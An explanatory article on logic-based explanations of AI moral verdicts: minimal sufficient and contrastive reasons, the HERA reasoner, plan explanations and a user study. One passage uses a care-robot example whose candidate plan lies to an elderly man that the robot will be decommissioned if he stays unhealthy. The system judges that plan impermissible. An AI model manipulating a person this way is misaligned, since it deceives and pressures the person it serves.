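# Minimal sufficient reasons as faithful explanations of AI moral verdicts

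## What is a minimal sufficient reason for a moral verdict?

A minimal sufficient reason is a set of facts about a case that guarantees a model's verdict whatever the other facts are, and from which no fact can be removed without losing that guarantee. The idea comes from logic-based explainable AI, a branch of computer science that treats a model as a mathematical function and uses proofs to find which parts of an input determined the output. Most of the field's examples concern loans, diagnoses and college admissions, but the method applies just as well to a model that takes a description of an act and returns "wrong" or "permissible".

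AI systems that give moral verdicts include HERA, a program that tests acts against ethical principles written as logical formulas, and language models asked for a one-word moral judgment. In *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, Lindner and Möllney (2019) added a component to HERA that extracts minimal sufficient reasons. Suppose one of these systems condemns an act that hurts, deceives and insults someone. We may want to know whether the insult made any difference, or whether the lie would have been enough without the injury. Many explanation methods answer by giving each fact an importance score. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, remark that people often find such scores hard to interpret, whereas a sufficient reason is a condition stating that if certain facts hold, the verdict follows.

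### A model with four features

Take a deliberately crude model of wrongdoing. It looks at four features of an act, each either present (1) or absent (0): harm, deception, a broken promise and rudeness. The verdict is "wrong" when

3·harm + 2·deception + 2·broken promise + 1·rudeness ≥ 4

and "permissible" otherwise. Nobody need think these weights are the right ones. A case is one complete description of an act, with a value for every feature, so this model has sixteen possible cases. In the case to explain, all four features are present. The score is 8, twice what the verdict "wrong" needs.

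If we hold harm and deception at their actual values and let the other two features vary, we get four cases, with scores of 5, 6, 7 and 8, and the verdict on all of them is "wrong". Harm and deception together are therefore a sufficient reason, which is a set of the case's feature values that guarantees the verdict for every allowed value of the other features. Deception and rudeness usually go with a verdict of "wrong", since adding either harm or a broken promise takes the score past 4. But they are not a sufficient reason, because on their own they reach only 3, and one counterexample is enough to break the guarantee.

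Every feature in this model can only push the score up, which makes checking easy. The worst case for a proposed reason is always the one where everything outside it is absent, so a set is sufficient exactly when its own weights add up to 4 or more. No single feature manages that. Among the pairs, four do:

- {harm, deception}, with a total of 5
- {harm, broken promise}, also 5
- {harm, rudeness}, 4
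- {deception, broken promise}, 4

Each of these pairs is a minimal sufficient reason, because neither feature is sufficient alone. Any three features are also sufficient, but not minimal, because they always include one of the four pairs. Rudeness has the lowest weight in the model but still belongs to a minimal reason, because harm alone falls one point short.

In symbols, let f be the model, x the case, and S a set of features. Write (x_S; z) for the case that takes its values for the features in S from x and all its other values from some case z. Bassan and colleagues then define S as sufficient for x when

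f(x_S; z) = f(x) for every z.

The guarantee has to hold for every altered case within some range, and a different range can yield different reasons. The example allows all sixteen combinations. If deceiving someone always meant breaking a promise to them, the range would exclude cases with deception and no broken promise. Deception alone would then be sufficient, because its 2 points would always come with another 2 for the broken promise.

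### Minimal and smallest

A minimal sufficient reason stops being sufficient if any feature is removed, but it is not always the shortest sufficient reason. All four reasons in the example have two features. If the threshold rises from 4 to 5, the minimal sufficient reasons become {harm, deception}, {harm, broken promise} and {deception, broken promise, rudeness}. The last has three features and is still minimal because no two of them reach 5. Only the two pairs are smallest sufficient reasons, meaning that no sufficient reason has fewer features. Every smallest sufficient reason is also minimal.

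The same thing happens in models that were not designed to demonstrate it. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) analyses a small probabilistic model that admits or rejects university applicants on four features: work experience, whether the applicant is applying for the first time, the entrance exam and grades. An applicant with all four in their favour has three minimal reasons for admission. One is work experience and good grades. The other two combine the exam result and the first-time application with either work experience or good grades.

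A single verdict can also have many minimal sufficient reasons. Shih and colleagues trained a second model to predict the party of members of the US House of Representatives from sixteen votes. Its correct classification of one Republican had 30 minimal sufficient reasons, and even the two shortest contained nine votes each. Someone shown only one of the 30 would learn something true about the model but miss a good deal. The definition doesn't specify which one to show, so whoever presents the explanation has to choose.

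### What would have flipped the verdict

A person whom a model has condemned may care less about what was enough for the verdict than about what would have prevented it. For that they need a contrastive reason, which is a minimal set of features that can be changed to flip the verdict while the rest of the case stays the same. In the notation above, a set C can flip the verdict when f(z_C; x) ≠ f(x) for at least one z, where the features in C now take their values from z and the rest keep theirs from x. Sufficiency instead requires the verdict to stay the same for every z.

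In the four-feature case, the score has to fall from 8 to 3 or less, so the removed features must have a total weight of at least 5. Three minimal sets are heavy enough, namely {harm, deception}, {harm, broken promise} and {deception, broken promise, rudeness}. Removing harm and rudeness is not enough, since deception and the broken promise still add up to 4. The set {harm, deception} appears on both lists because those two features suffice for the verdict and removing both undoes it.

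The word "can" in the definition matters when features have more than two values, because some changes to the features in a contrastive reason may flip the verdict while others don't. In *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, Darwiche and Ji (2022) describe a rejected applicant whose medium grades and failed essay together form a contrastive reason. The model would admit the applicant with high grades and a passed essay, but not with low grades and a passed essay. This problem doesn't arise with yes-or-no features, because each has only one other value.

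The two kinds of reason turn out to be tightly linked. Set the contrastive reasons of the example against the sufficient ones, and every pairing has at least one feature in common:

| Contrastive reason | {harm, deception} | {harm, promise} | {harm, rudeness} | {deception, promise} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {harm, deception} | harm, deception | harm | harm | deception |
| {harm, promise} | harm | harm, promise | harm | promise |
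| {deception, promise, rudeness} | deception | promise | rudeness | deception, promise |

Whatever the weights, every contrastive reason shares at least one feature with every sufficient reason. If the two had no features in common, changing the contrastive reason would leave the sufficient reason intact. The sufficient reason guarantees the verdict, so the verdict could not flip, but a contrastive reason is by definition a set of features that can be changed to flip it. Conversely, if a set of features overlaps with every sufficient reason, some change within that set must flip the verdict, because the features outside it cannot include a whole sufficient reason and so holding them fixed does not guarantee the verdict.

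Contrastive reasons are therefore exactly the minimal sets that overlap with every minimal sufficient reason, and the same holds with the two kinds swapped. Mathematicians call such sets minimal hitting sets. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues proved the result for machine-learning models in general in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020), building on Raymond Reiter's 1980s work on diagnosing faulty systems. A complete list of either kind is enough to reconstruct the other, and *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) describes the link as instrumental for listing reasons.

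If changing one feature alone flips the verdict, that feature must belong to every sufficient reason, because a reason without it would still guarantee the verdict after the change. In the original case, no single change flips the verdict, since even without harm, the heaviest feature, the score is still 5. No feature appears in all four minimal reasons either. If the agent had kept the promise, the score would be 6, and the minimal sufficient reasons would be {harm, deception} and {harm, rudeness}. Harm is in both, and removing it lowers the score to 3, which makes the act permissible.

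The converse also holds for yes-or-no features. Darwiche and Hirth (2020) proved in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* that if every sufficient reason includes a feature, changing that feature alone must change the verdict. They use this result to look for bias. Their invented applicant Scott is admitted for four different minimal reasons, all of which include coming from a rich hometown, so Scott would be rejected if the hometown were not rich. Robin, who differs only in being a first-time applicant, has five minimal reasons, two of which don't include the hometown, so the decision on Robin is unbiased. But the other three do include it, which is enough for Darwiche and Hirth to infer that the model will make a biased decision on some applicant.

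The guarantee covers only one change at a time. For example, a fairness rule might permit giving a bonus to both of two equal colleagues or to neither, but not to just one. If both get a bonus, each bonus is essential to the verdict "permissible", because withdrawing only one changes the verdict to "impermissible". Withdrawing both leaves the verdict "permissible", but for a different reason.

Absent features can be reasons too. In the four-feature model, a rude deception that harms nobody and breaks no promise scores 3, so the verdict is "permissible". The only minimal sufficient reason is {no harm, no broken promise}, since with those two absences fixed, the score cannot exceed 3 whether or not the act is deceptive or rude. Darwiche and Hirth allow the word "because" when there is only one minimal sufficient reason, so we can say the act is permissible because it does no harm and breaks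 no promise. The condemned act with all four features has no "because" in this strict sense, since it has four minimal sufficient reasons and nothing singles out one of them as *the* reason.

### The same definitions in logic

Much of the literature states all this in the vocabulary of propositional logic, and a few terms are enough to read it. Write H, D, P and R for the presence of harm, deception, a broken promise and rudeness. A literal is one of these letters or its negation, so that ¬H means "no harm". The model's condition for "wrong" then becomes a formula:

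(H ∧ D) ∨ (H ∧ P) ∨ (H ∧ R) ∨ (D ∧ P)

where ∧ is "and" and ∨ is "or". An implicant of a formula is a string of literals joined by "and" whose truth guarantees the truth of the formula. It is a prime implicant if no shorter part of it would do. The four bracketed pairs are the prime implicants of this formula, and they are also the four minimal sufficient reasons.

An implicate works in the opposite direction. It is a string of literals joined by "or" that must be true whenever the formula is, and it is prime if no shorter part of it must be. The same condition for "wrong" is equivalent to

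(H ∨ D) ∧ (H ∨ P) ∧ (D ∨ P ∨ R)

and these three brackets, its prime implicates, match the three contrastive reasons. Making a whole bracket false makes the formula false, which is what flipping the verdict amounts to.

The match is this neat only because every feature is present in the case. In general, a prime implicant counts as a reason only if it is true of the case. When the agent keeps the promise, the two pairs containing P are false, which leaves (H ∧ D) ∨ (H ∧ R). Darwiche and Hirth call this the complete reason for the verdict. It simplifies to H ∧ (D ∨ R), whose prime implicates, H and D ∨ R, correspond to the contrastive reasons for that case, {harm} and {deception, rudeness}. Darwiche and Ji proved that this correspondence holds in general.

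### Origin and names

Prime implicants are much older than explainable AI. In *The Problem of Simplifying Truth Functions*, the philosopher W. V. Quine (1952) sought a practical mechanical way to reduce a logical formula to its simplest equivalent, not a way to explain verdicts on particular cases. Claude Shannon had shown that such formulas correspond to electric circuits, so a simpler formula could mean a simpler circuit. Quine proved that the simplest way to write a formula as alternatives joined by "or" uses only prime implicants.

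Shih and colleagues made the connection in 2018. They converted probabilistic classifiers into decision diagrams with identical outputs, then looked for the prime implicants that a particular input satisfied, which they called "PI-explanations". A few months later, *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018; AAAI 2019) extended the approach to any model that can be written as logical or arithmetical constraints, including neural networks. Its term, "abductive explanation", is still common. Darwiche and Hirth preferred "sufficient reason", which Lindner and Möllney had already used for moral verdicts.

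These names all refer to the same object, although Darwiche and Hirth include minimality in their definition of "sufficient reason" and Bassan and colleagues do not. "Necessary reason" is used less consistently. Darwiche and Ji use it to mean a contrastive reason, so the four-feature case has three of them. Darwiche and Hirth had earlier reserved the term for a verdict with a single sufficient reason, and in that sense the same case has none. Lindner and Möllney use it for prime implicates of the ethical principle itself, which may differ from those of the complete reason for one case.

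### Faithful and plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects how the model reasons. They worry about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. A judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, may rely on the explanation even if it has little to do with what produced the prediction. There is still no settled test of faithfulness for explanations in words. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem, since the available measures rest on different assumptions and can disagree. We can prove whether a minimal sufficient reason is faithful in a narrower sense, because it states which inputs lead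 to which verdicts, but not the steps in between. Its definition doesn't require it to be plausible. For example, {harm, rudeness} is a correct reason for the verdict "wrong" in the four-feature model, but many people would find it odd.

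## How does a rule-based ethical reasoner find the reasons for its verdicts?

A rule-based ethical reasoner applies explicit moral rules to a description of a situation. If the rules are already logical formulas, a program can search them for prime implicants without first translating a statistical model into logic. HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents), to which Lindner and Möllney added reason extraction, works this way. Given a model of a situation and an ethical principle, it judges an act permissible exactly when the principle's formula is true of the situation.

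Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017) describe the original software in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*. They gave it several principles, including utilitarianism and the principle of double effect, instead of trying to pick the right one. They argue that more people are likely to accept an act if several principles allow it, and that a robot can hesitate and ask a human if the principles disagree. HERA's verdicts, and the reasons for them, are therefore always relative to a particular principle.

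### A situation as a causal model

Lindner and Möllney use a trolley problem with one person on each track. A runaway trolley is heading for person 1. A bystander can pull a lever to send it down a second track, where it will kill person 2. HERA represents this as a causal agency model, which contains:

- two actions, pull and refrain, of which the agent performs exactly one
- two consequences, d1 (person 1 dies) and d2 (person 2 dies)
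- an equation that fixes each consequence, here d1 := ¬pull and d2 := pull
- the intentions behind each action: someone who pulls intends to pull and to save person 1, while someone who refrains intends only to refrain
- a utility for each action and consequence: −1 for a death, +1 for a survival and 0 for either action

HERA can then check whether statements about utility, intention and causation are true. Bad(x) is true if x has negative utility, and Good(x) is true if x has positive utility. I(x) is true if the agent intends x. Causes(x, y) is true if x is a but-for cause of y, meaning that x and y both hold and y would not have held without x. For example, pulling the lever causes d2, because person 2 dies and would have lived if the bystander had not pulled it.

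If the bystander refrains, person 1 dies, but HERA doesn't count refraining as the cause. The action "refrain" appears in none of the equations, so when HERA sets it to false and changes nothing else in the model, the lever stays where it was and person 1 still dies. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel deliberately designed it this way, so that refraining can let harm happen but never directly cause it. Anyone who thinks that letting a person die can cause the death will disagree with HERA before it applies any ethical principle.

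### Principles as formulas

Under HERA's deontological principle, only the act itself matters, and an act α is permissible if and only if ¬Bad(α). Pulling the lever and refraining both have a utility of 0, so both are permissible. In many textbooks, deontology forbids pulling the lever, and Lindner and Möllney point out that HERA would give the same verdict if the modeller assigned pulling a negative utility. The formula would not change, but the modeller would be making a different decision about whether pulling the lever and killing a person are the same act.

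The do-no-harm principle looks at what the act causes. An act α is permissible if and only if, for every consequence c,

Bad(c) → ¬Causes(α, c)

where the arrow means "if … then". An act can leave plenty of harm in the world and still pass, provided that the act did not cause it. This principle forbids pulling, which causes person 2's death, and permits refraining, which causes nothing.

### Why refraining is permissible

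To find the reasons for a verdict, HERA first writes the principle out for the act and consequences in question. For refraining, the do-no-harm principle becomes four conditionals joined by "and", one for each death and one for each survival. Two of them concern things that don't happen when the agent refrains, namely person 1's survival and person 2's death. Nothing can cause an event that doesn't occur, so these two hold automatically and we can drop them. That leaves

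(Bad(d1) → ¬Causes(refrain, d1)) ∧ (Bad(¬d2) → ¬Causes(refrain, ¬d2))

"If A then B" is equivalent to "not A, or B", so we can rewrite the formula as

(¬Bad(d1) ∨ ¬Causes(refrain, d1)) ∧ (¬Bad(¬d2) ∨ ¬Causes(refrain, ¬d2))

Each bracket needs at least one true statement. Picking one from each gives four prime implicants, and HERA keeps those that are true of the situation:

| Prime implicant | True when the agent refrains? |
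|---|---|
| ¬Causes(refrain, d1) ∧ ¬Causes(refrain, ¬d2) | Yes |
| ¬Causes(refrain, d1) ∧ ¬Bad(¬d2) | Yes |
| ¬Bad(d1) ∧ ¬Causes(refrain, ¬d2) | No, because person 1's death is bad |
| ¬Bad(d1) ∧ ¬Bad(¬d2) | No, because person 1's death is bad |

The published paper has an error in the two rows that are false here. Both mention the badness of person 1's survival, which does not appear in the formula above. As printed, they would not guarantee the verdict. For instance, if neither the death nor the survival of person 1 were bad, refraining could still be impermissible, because it might cause person 2's survival and that might be bad. *Berechnung von Gründen unter verschiedenen ethischen Prinzipien* (Möllney, 2019), a bachelor's thesis on computing reasons, gives the correct pattern in the same derivation with five people on one track and one on the other. The error doesn't affect HERA's explanation,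 since neither row is true of the case.

The two true rows are the minimal sufficient reasons why refraining is permissible. One is that refraining causes neither person 1's death nor person 2's survival. The other is both that it does not cause person 1's death and that person 2's survival is not bad.

The choice of features explains why nobody would say either of these things in conversation. In the four-feature model of wrongdoing, the features were facts such as harm and deception. Here they are statements such as "refraining causes this death" and "this survival is bad", and the alternatives include situations in which somebody's survival is bad. To guarantee the verdict, a reason has to rule out those situations too.

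Picking one statement from each bracket by hand is impractical for larger formulas, so HERA uses a solver to list every combination of truth values that satisfies the formula. A second program removes combinations that make no sense, such as those where something is both good and bad or two things cause each other. HERA then searches the remaining combinations for the smallest parts that still guarantee that the formula is true. This procedure is too slow for real-time use.

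The method needs only the formula that produced the verdict, so it can find reasons for verdicts under any principle added to HERA without extra modelling. For example, *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) added the Kantian rule against treating people merely as means. Its formula contains statements about whether the agent treats a person as a means and as an end, and a reason under that principle would contain those statements.

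### What would have made refraining wrong

Lindner and Möllney also extract what they call necessary reasons, which start from the prime implicates of the formula. For refraining, the prime implicates are the formula's two brackets. Refraining would be impermissible if either bracket were false, that is, if refraining caused person 1's death and the death were bad, or if it caused person 2's survival and the survival were bad.

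Person 1's death is bad already, however. It would be strange to tell someone that refraining would have been wrong if the death had been bad and the agent had caused it, although this is true. HERA therefore removes whatever already holds in the situation, which leaves two necessary reasons:

- ¬Causes(refrain, d1)
- ¬Causes(refrain, ¬d2) ∨ ¬Bad(¬d2)

After this trimming, the necessary reasons match the contrastive reasons for the case. The verdict would flip with one change if refraining caused person 1's death, or with two changes if refraining caused person 2's survival and that survival were bad.

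### The part worth mentioning

HERA can also give a shorter explanation, which takes its form from a theory of causation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions*, the philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed that causes are at a minimum INUS conditions, meaning each is an Insufficient but Necessary part of a condition that is itself Unnecessary but Sufficient. For example, a short circuit that burns down a house would not have started the fire without something flammable nearby, but it was an essential part of a set of conditions that together were enough. A different set of conditions, such as a dropped cigarette on a sofa, could also have burned the house down.

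In the trolley case, exactly one statement fits this description: refraining does not cause person 1's death. It belongs to both minimal sufficient reasons, and neither is sufficient without it. It isn't sufficient alone, because refraining might still cause something else that is bad. Neither of the two reasons is necessary, since the other is also sufficient. So HERA can report that refraining is permissible because it does not cause the death of person 1. This sounds like something a person might say, and it singles out the fact that matters most in the case. But this shorter explanation no longer guarantees the verdict. Someone who took it as a general rule, that an act is permissible as long as it doesn't kill person 1, would get other cases wrong.

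The definition does not cover every verdict under the deontological principle. Under that principle, refraining is permissible because it is not bad, and this one fact is both necessary and sufficient. Mackie's condition requires a reason to be insufficient on its own, so strictly there is no INUS reason here, even though the explanation is clear. Lindner and Möllney therefore weakened the condition so that HERA accepts any necessary reason whose statements all appear together in one sufficient reason, even if they make up the whole of it.

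### Why pulling is impermissible

When HERA judges an act impermissible, the principle's formula is false, so there is nothing in it to satisfy. HERA negates the formula and looks for reasons why the negation is true. Under the do-no-harm principle, the negated formula states that at least one consequence is bad and the act causes it. Only one consequence of pulling qualifies, which gives a single minimal sufficient reason:

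Bad(d2) ∧ Causes(pull, d2)

Pulling is impermissible because person 2's death is bad and pulling causes it. Each of these two facts is also a necessary reason, because removing either would make pulling permissible. Each also passes the INUS test.

Now suppose that pulling the lever kills both people. There are two minimal sufficient reasons, one for each death:

- Bad(d1) ∧ Causes(pull, d1)
- Bad(d2) ∧ Causes(pull, d2)

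To make this act permissible, something has to change about both deaths. The necessary reasons therefore combine one statement about person 1 with one about person 2, and there are four ways to do it:

- Bad(d1) ∨ Bad(d2)
- Bad(d1) ∨ Causes(pull, d2)
- Causes(pull, d1) ∨ Bad(d2)
- Causes(pull, d1) ∨ Causes(pull, d2)

Every necessary reason mentions both deaths and every sufficient reason mentions only one, so no necessary reason is contained in a sufficient one. HERA therefore finds no INUS reason, even under the weakened condition. Philosophers call this overdetermination, because either death alone would have settled the verdict. Oddly, an act that kills two people gets less of an explanation than an act that kills one. Lindner and Möllney treat this as proof that INUS reasons sometimes don't exist, and they advise that any software turning reasons into sentences should be able to use sufficient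 or necessary reasons instead.

Overdetermination has this effect only when the changes needed to flip the verdict don't all fall within one sufficient reason. The four-feature case was also overdetermined, but {harm, deception} was both a sufficient and a contrastive reason there, so that pair would pass HERA's test.

### Reasons that people can follow

Möllney wrote down by hand what a good explanation should contain under each of five principles, then compared this with the program's output. The program's reasons were correct but often hard to understand. For example, one necessary reason why pulling the lever is wrong was just that someone's death is bad. That doesn't explain the verdict to someone who doesn't know that pulling the lever causes the death, or that the principle forbids causing harm.

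A case about a hijacked plane produced a stranger result. Terrorists plan to fly 100 passengers into a building with 500 people inside, and the government can shoot the plane down over a desert. Möllney tested the Pareto principle, which forbids an option if an alternative is better in some respect and worse in none. Shooting leaves the passengers no worse off, since they die either way, and saves everyone in the building, so the principle forbids doing nothing. One of the program's necessary reasons for this verdict was that the passengers die. This is correct, because if doing nothing spared the passengers, shooting would be worse in one respect and the principle would no longer forbid doing nothing. But a listener would need to know both the model and the principle to see why.

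Möllney traced much of the trouble to the way the program splits a condition into pieces. "Pulling causes the death" and "the death is bad" belong together but appear in separate reasons. The proposed remedy replaces each such condition with a single letter before the search and restores the full condition afterwards. Pulling then has one reason, both necessary and sufficient, which is that it causes a death and the death is bad.

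This makes most of the explanations easier to read, and it also shows how much a minimal reason depends on vocabulary. The modeller decides what counts as one feature, so the list of minimal sufficient reasons changes even though the situation, the principle and the verdict stay the same. The remedy does not help when pulling kills two people, because each death then becomes a single feature that is sufficient by itself, and the only necessary reason still mentions both deaths.

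Lindner and Möllney acknowledge that their explanations don't account for what the listener already knows. They also raise the philosopher Michael Stocker's doubt about whether principles are always the right kind of reason to give.

### From single acts to plans

Robots usually carry out sequences of actions, and a sequence can be wrong because of any of its steps. Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, extended the method to plans. Their example is a plan with three actions, a1, a2 and a3, of which a1 is good and the other two are bad. Under the deontological principle, a plan is permissible only if it contains no bad action:

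¬Bad(a1) ∧ ¬Bad(a2) ∧ ¬Bad(a3)

One bad action is enough to make the plan impermissible, so the possible sufficient reasons are {Bad(a1)}, {Bad(a2)} and {Bad(a3)}. Action a1 is good, which leaves {Bad(a2)} and {Bad(a3)}. The system could give either reason. For example, it could truthfully explain that the plan is impermissible because a2 is bad. But a user who then removed a2 would still have an impermissible plan, because a3 is also bad.

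The necessary reason is the minimal hitting set of the sufficient ones, {Bad(a2), Bad(a3)}, so the user should avoid both actions. As in the two-deaths problem, the verdict has two separate grounds, and no necessary reason is contained in a sufficient one. Krarup and colleagues' system reports the necessary reason, so it can always give a reason, and that reason is useful to someone who wants to repair the plan.

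They also redefined causation. A plan causes an outcome if the outcome holds at the end and some action in the plan had it as an effect. This avoids a weakness of the but-for test. If two actions in a plan would each have produced the same harm, removing only one would not have prevented it, so neither counts as a cause under the but-for test. The new definition counts the harm as caused by the plan.

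Users can ask the system why a plan includes one action rather than another. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier version, using the example of a care robot whose goal is to get an elderly man called Frank to exercise. The robot can beg him, or it can lie that its owners will decommission it if he stays unhealthy. The system finds a plan of each kind, extracts a reason for each verdict and presents the two together. The plan that includes lying is impermissible because lying is bad, while the plan that includes begging is permissible because begging is not bad. Krarup and colleagues call this comparison of two plans a contrastive explanation. It differs from a contrastive reason, which concerns a single case.

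The 2022 system can also handle a request that conflicts with the principle. Imagine a rail controller whose software, following the do-no-harm principle, recommends letting a train kill five people instead of diverting it towards one. The controller asks why it didn't recommend pulling the lever. The software searches for a plan that includes pulling the lever and satisfies the principle, but finds none. It then drops the principle, builds a plan that includes pulling the lever, and reports that this plan is impermissible because it causes one person's death. If the controller asks again under utilitarianism, pulling the lever becomes permissible because saving five people leads to a better outcome than saving one.

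### Do the explanations help people?

Krarup and colleagues tested whether such explanations teach people how a robot judges. They recruited 300 people online and analysed the answers of 245, leaving out anyone who took less than 3 minutes or more than 30. Each participant read the five-against-one trolley problem and then a robot's verdict with an explanation. The explanation followed one of three principles (deontological, utilitarian or do-no-harm) and either covered only pulling the lever or compared pulling with refraining. That made six groups of about 40 people.

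Participants then read about a different dilemma, in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy man off a bridge into its path. They were asked to set their own moral views aside and rate how likely the robot was to judge that pushing is ethical, that refraining is ethical, that both are, or that neither is.

People who had read a utilitarian explanation thought the robot more likely to approve of pushing, and less likely to approve of refraining, than people who had read a deontological or do-no-harm explanation. All these differences were statistically significant, with or without the comparison between the two options.

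The most telling result comes from two of the groups that read only about pulling the lever. Both read that pulling it is permissible, but one was given the reason that pulling a lever is not inherently bad, and the other that saving five lives is better than saving one. Only this difference in reasons could have led the groups to different predictions about the man on the bridge. The do-no-harm groups are harder to interpret because they read a different verdict as well as a different reason.

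Comparing the two options did not help significantly. The largest differences in its favour had p-values of 0.065 and 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Krarup and colleagues suggest that people may make the comparison for themselves, or that the simpler explanations already contained enough information. The do-no-harm principle may be an exception, since learning that pulling causes a death doesn't reveal the robot's verdict on refraining.

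Because every group received an explanation, the study can't show how much better people do with one than with a verdict alone. It also used only simple principles and one pair of closely related dilemmas. The deontological groups' explanation, "pulling a lever is not inherently bad", left out how the robot rates pushing a man to his death. Participants presumably assumed that the robot would share the ordinary view, which may not hold for a robot whose utilities somebody chose badly.

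This study is the latest on explaining moral verdicts listed on Ulm University's *Jun.-Prof. Dr. Felix Lindner✝* page, which also records Lindner's death in April 2023. The HERA software is still on GitHub, and the University of Edinburgh's *Machine Ethics* course materials direct students to it for a hands-on session.

### When the model is wrong

A reason extracted from HERA is true of HERA's model, which a person had to build. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) praises HERA's flexibility but objects that the agent cannot revise its causal model when it gets new information or enters a new environment.

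Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, give an example from Juno, a re-implementation of HERA. They modelled a smart home that controls the lights, can tell people to evacuate, and follows the principle of double effect. This principle permits an act if the act itself is not bad, the agent intends something good and nothing bad, no bad consequence is a means to a good one, and the good outweighs the bad overall. The developers expected the house to respond to a fire at night by turning on the lights and telling everyone to evacuate, but it would not give the evacuation order.

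The developers had given "the lights are on" a utility of −1, because lighting uses electricity, and "people are safe" a utility of 10. In the dark, people need the lights on to see their way out. So a bad consequence, the lights being on, was a means to a good one, which the principle forbids however large the benefit. Dennis and Fisher had not fully grasped this condition when they built the model. They argue that asking the people affected to approve such a model is not enough, because many of those people would have missed the problem too.

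Extracting a reason for the verdict would have made it clear that something had gone wrong. One sufficient reason is that the lights being on is bad, people's safety is good, and the lights cause the safety. The simplified model that Dennis and Fisher print contains another, because it lists the lights being on as an intended consequence of switching them on, and the principle forbids intending anything bad. A developer who saw only one of these reasons might fix it and find that the house still did not evacuate people. Dennis and Fisher came to favour a repair that treats the use of resources as a further consequence of the lights being on. This removes both reasons, provided that the lights themselves no longer count as bad and nobody intends the resource use.

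They also tried to verify that the house would always evacuate in a fire, day or night, whatever else was happening. In effect, this checks whether the fire alone is a sufficient reason to evacuate. The developers start with the reason they want and check whether the system acts on it, whereas HERA starts with a verdict and searches for the reason.

### Other rule-based reasoners

Many other systems can show which rules led to their decisions. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) names two kinds that can explicitly justify their reasoning: ethical governors, which check a robot's proposed actions against ethical rules, and GenEth, which learns an ethical principle from cases that ethicists have judged. *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (2019) proposes an agent that learns readable rules from examples and uses them to explain its actions. *Logic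 Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) recommends the same kind of learning for ethics because it needs few examples and people can inspect and adjust the resulting rules.

The rule that a system applied is not always a minimal sufficient reason, though. Suppose one rule makes an act wrong if it harms someone and deceives them, and another makes it wrong if it harms someone without deceiving them. A harmful deception triggers only the first rule, so the system would cite both the harm and the deception. But the harm alone guarantees the verdict, since every harmful act triggers one of the two rules.

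Exceptions cause the opposite problem. If lying is wrong unless it saves a life, a system might explain its verdict by citing only the lie. The lie alone doesn't guarantee the verdict, so a sufficient reason must also include the fact that no life was at stake. Rules with exceptions are common in this field, and *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* describes logics that allow them as especially promising for modelling moral machines. To get from the applied rule to a minimal sufficient reason, a program has to search the whole set of rules, as HERA searches the whole formula.

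More recent designs keep the moral rules in a separate component. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) describes an architecture in which one module uses explicit moral reasoning to decide which types of action are permitted. A second module picks the most effective action within those limits, and a guard enforces the limits. Prototypes exist for a reinforcement-learning agent (one that learns by trial and error) and for a language model. A sufficient reason extracted from the moral module would explain why an action was permitted, but not why the agent chose it over other permitted actions.

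## How do these reasons differ from a rationale given after the verdict?

A rationale is an explanation in words that a model or a person gives for a verdict, such as "this was wrong because it was deceptive". A minimal sufficient reason can look similar once software has turned it into a sentence, but it implies the same verdict in every case where the cited facts hold, so a single counterexample refutes it.

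Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, give an example from a model that sorts animals into classes. The model classified a pit viper as a reptile. Anchor, a program that explains verdicts by trying out variations of a case, attributed this to four facts, among them that the snake has no hair, has no fins and gives no milk. But all four are also true of a toad in the same dataset, which the model classifies as an amphibian. An exact search found six facts instead: no feathers, no milk, no fins, no legs, a backbone and a tail. The model will classify any animal with these six features as a reptile, whether or not such an animal exists.

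To check an explanation, Ignatiev and colleagues give a solver the model, the cited facts and the requirement that the verdict be different. Any case that fits all three is a counterexample, and the explanation holds if the solver proves that no such case exists. The same check works for a rationale, but someone must first match its words to the model's features, which can be a matter of judgment.

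### How a rationale can fail

In the model of wrongdoing, harm scores 3, deception and a broken promise 2 each, and rudeness 1, and a total of 4 or more makes an act wrong. Someone might say that the act with all four features was wrong because it was deceptive. But deception scores only 2, so the model permits an act whose only feature is deception. The verdict didn't depend on the deception either, since the act would still score 6 without it. We can truthfully say only that deception belongs to two of the four minimal sufficient reasons.

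A more cautious speaker might cite all four facts, which rules out counterexamples because only one case has all four features. But this rationale includes unnecessary facts, since harm and deception would have been enough. A listener might wrongly conclude that the model would have permitted a politer version of the same act.

A rationale can also cite something the model doesn't use. Someone who says the act was wrong because the victim was a friend is mistaken, because the model has no feature for friendship and would give the same verdict if the victim were a stranger. This kind of error is harder to spot when the speaker mixes it with real reasons. In "It harmed and deceived a friend", the harm and deception are enough to guarantee the verdict, and the friendship adds nothing.

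Such errors can benefit whoever gives the rationale. In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit must state its principal reasons, partly to discourage discrimination. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that if these reasons need not be faithful, a lender could give a harmless-sounding one when it really based the refusal on a protected characteristic.

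They also argue that a rationale can be read in more than one way. By "rationale" they mean a set of features that someone has picked out as important, but the point applies to sentences too. In the version of the case where the agent kept the promise, the act scores 6. "It was wrong because it did harm" is then true if it means that the verdict depended on the harm, since the score without it is 3, but false if it means that the harm was enough, since harm alone also scores 3.

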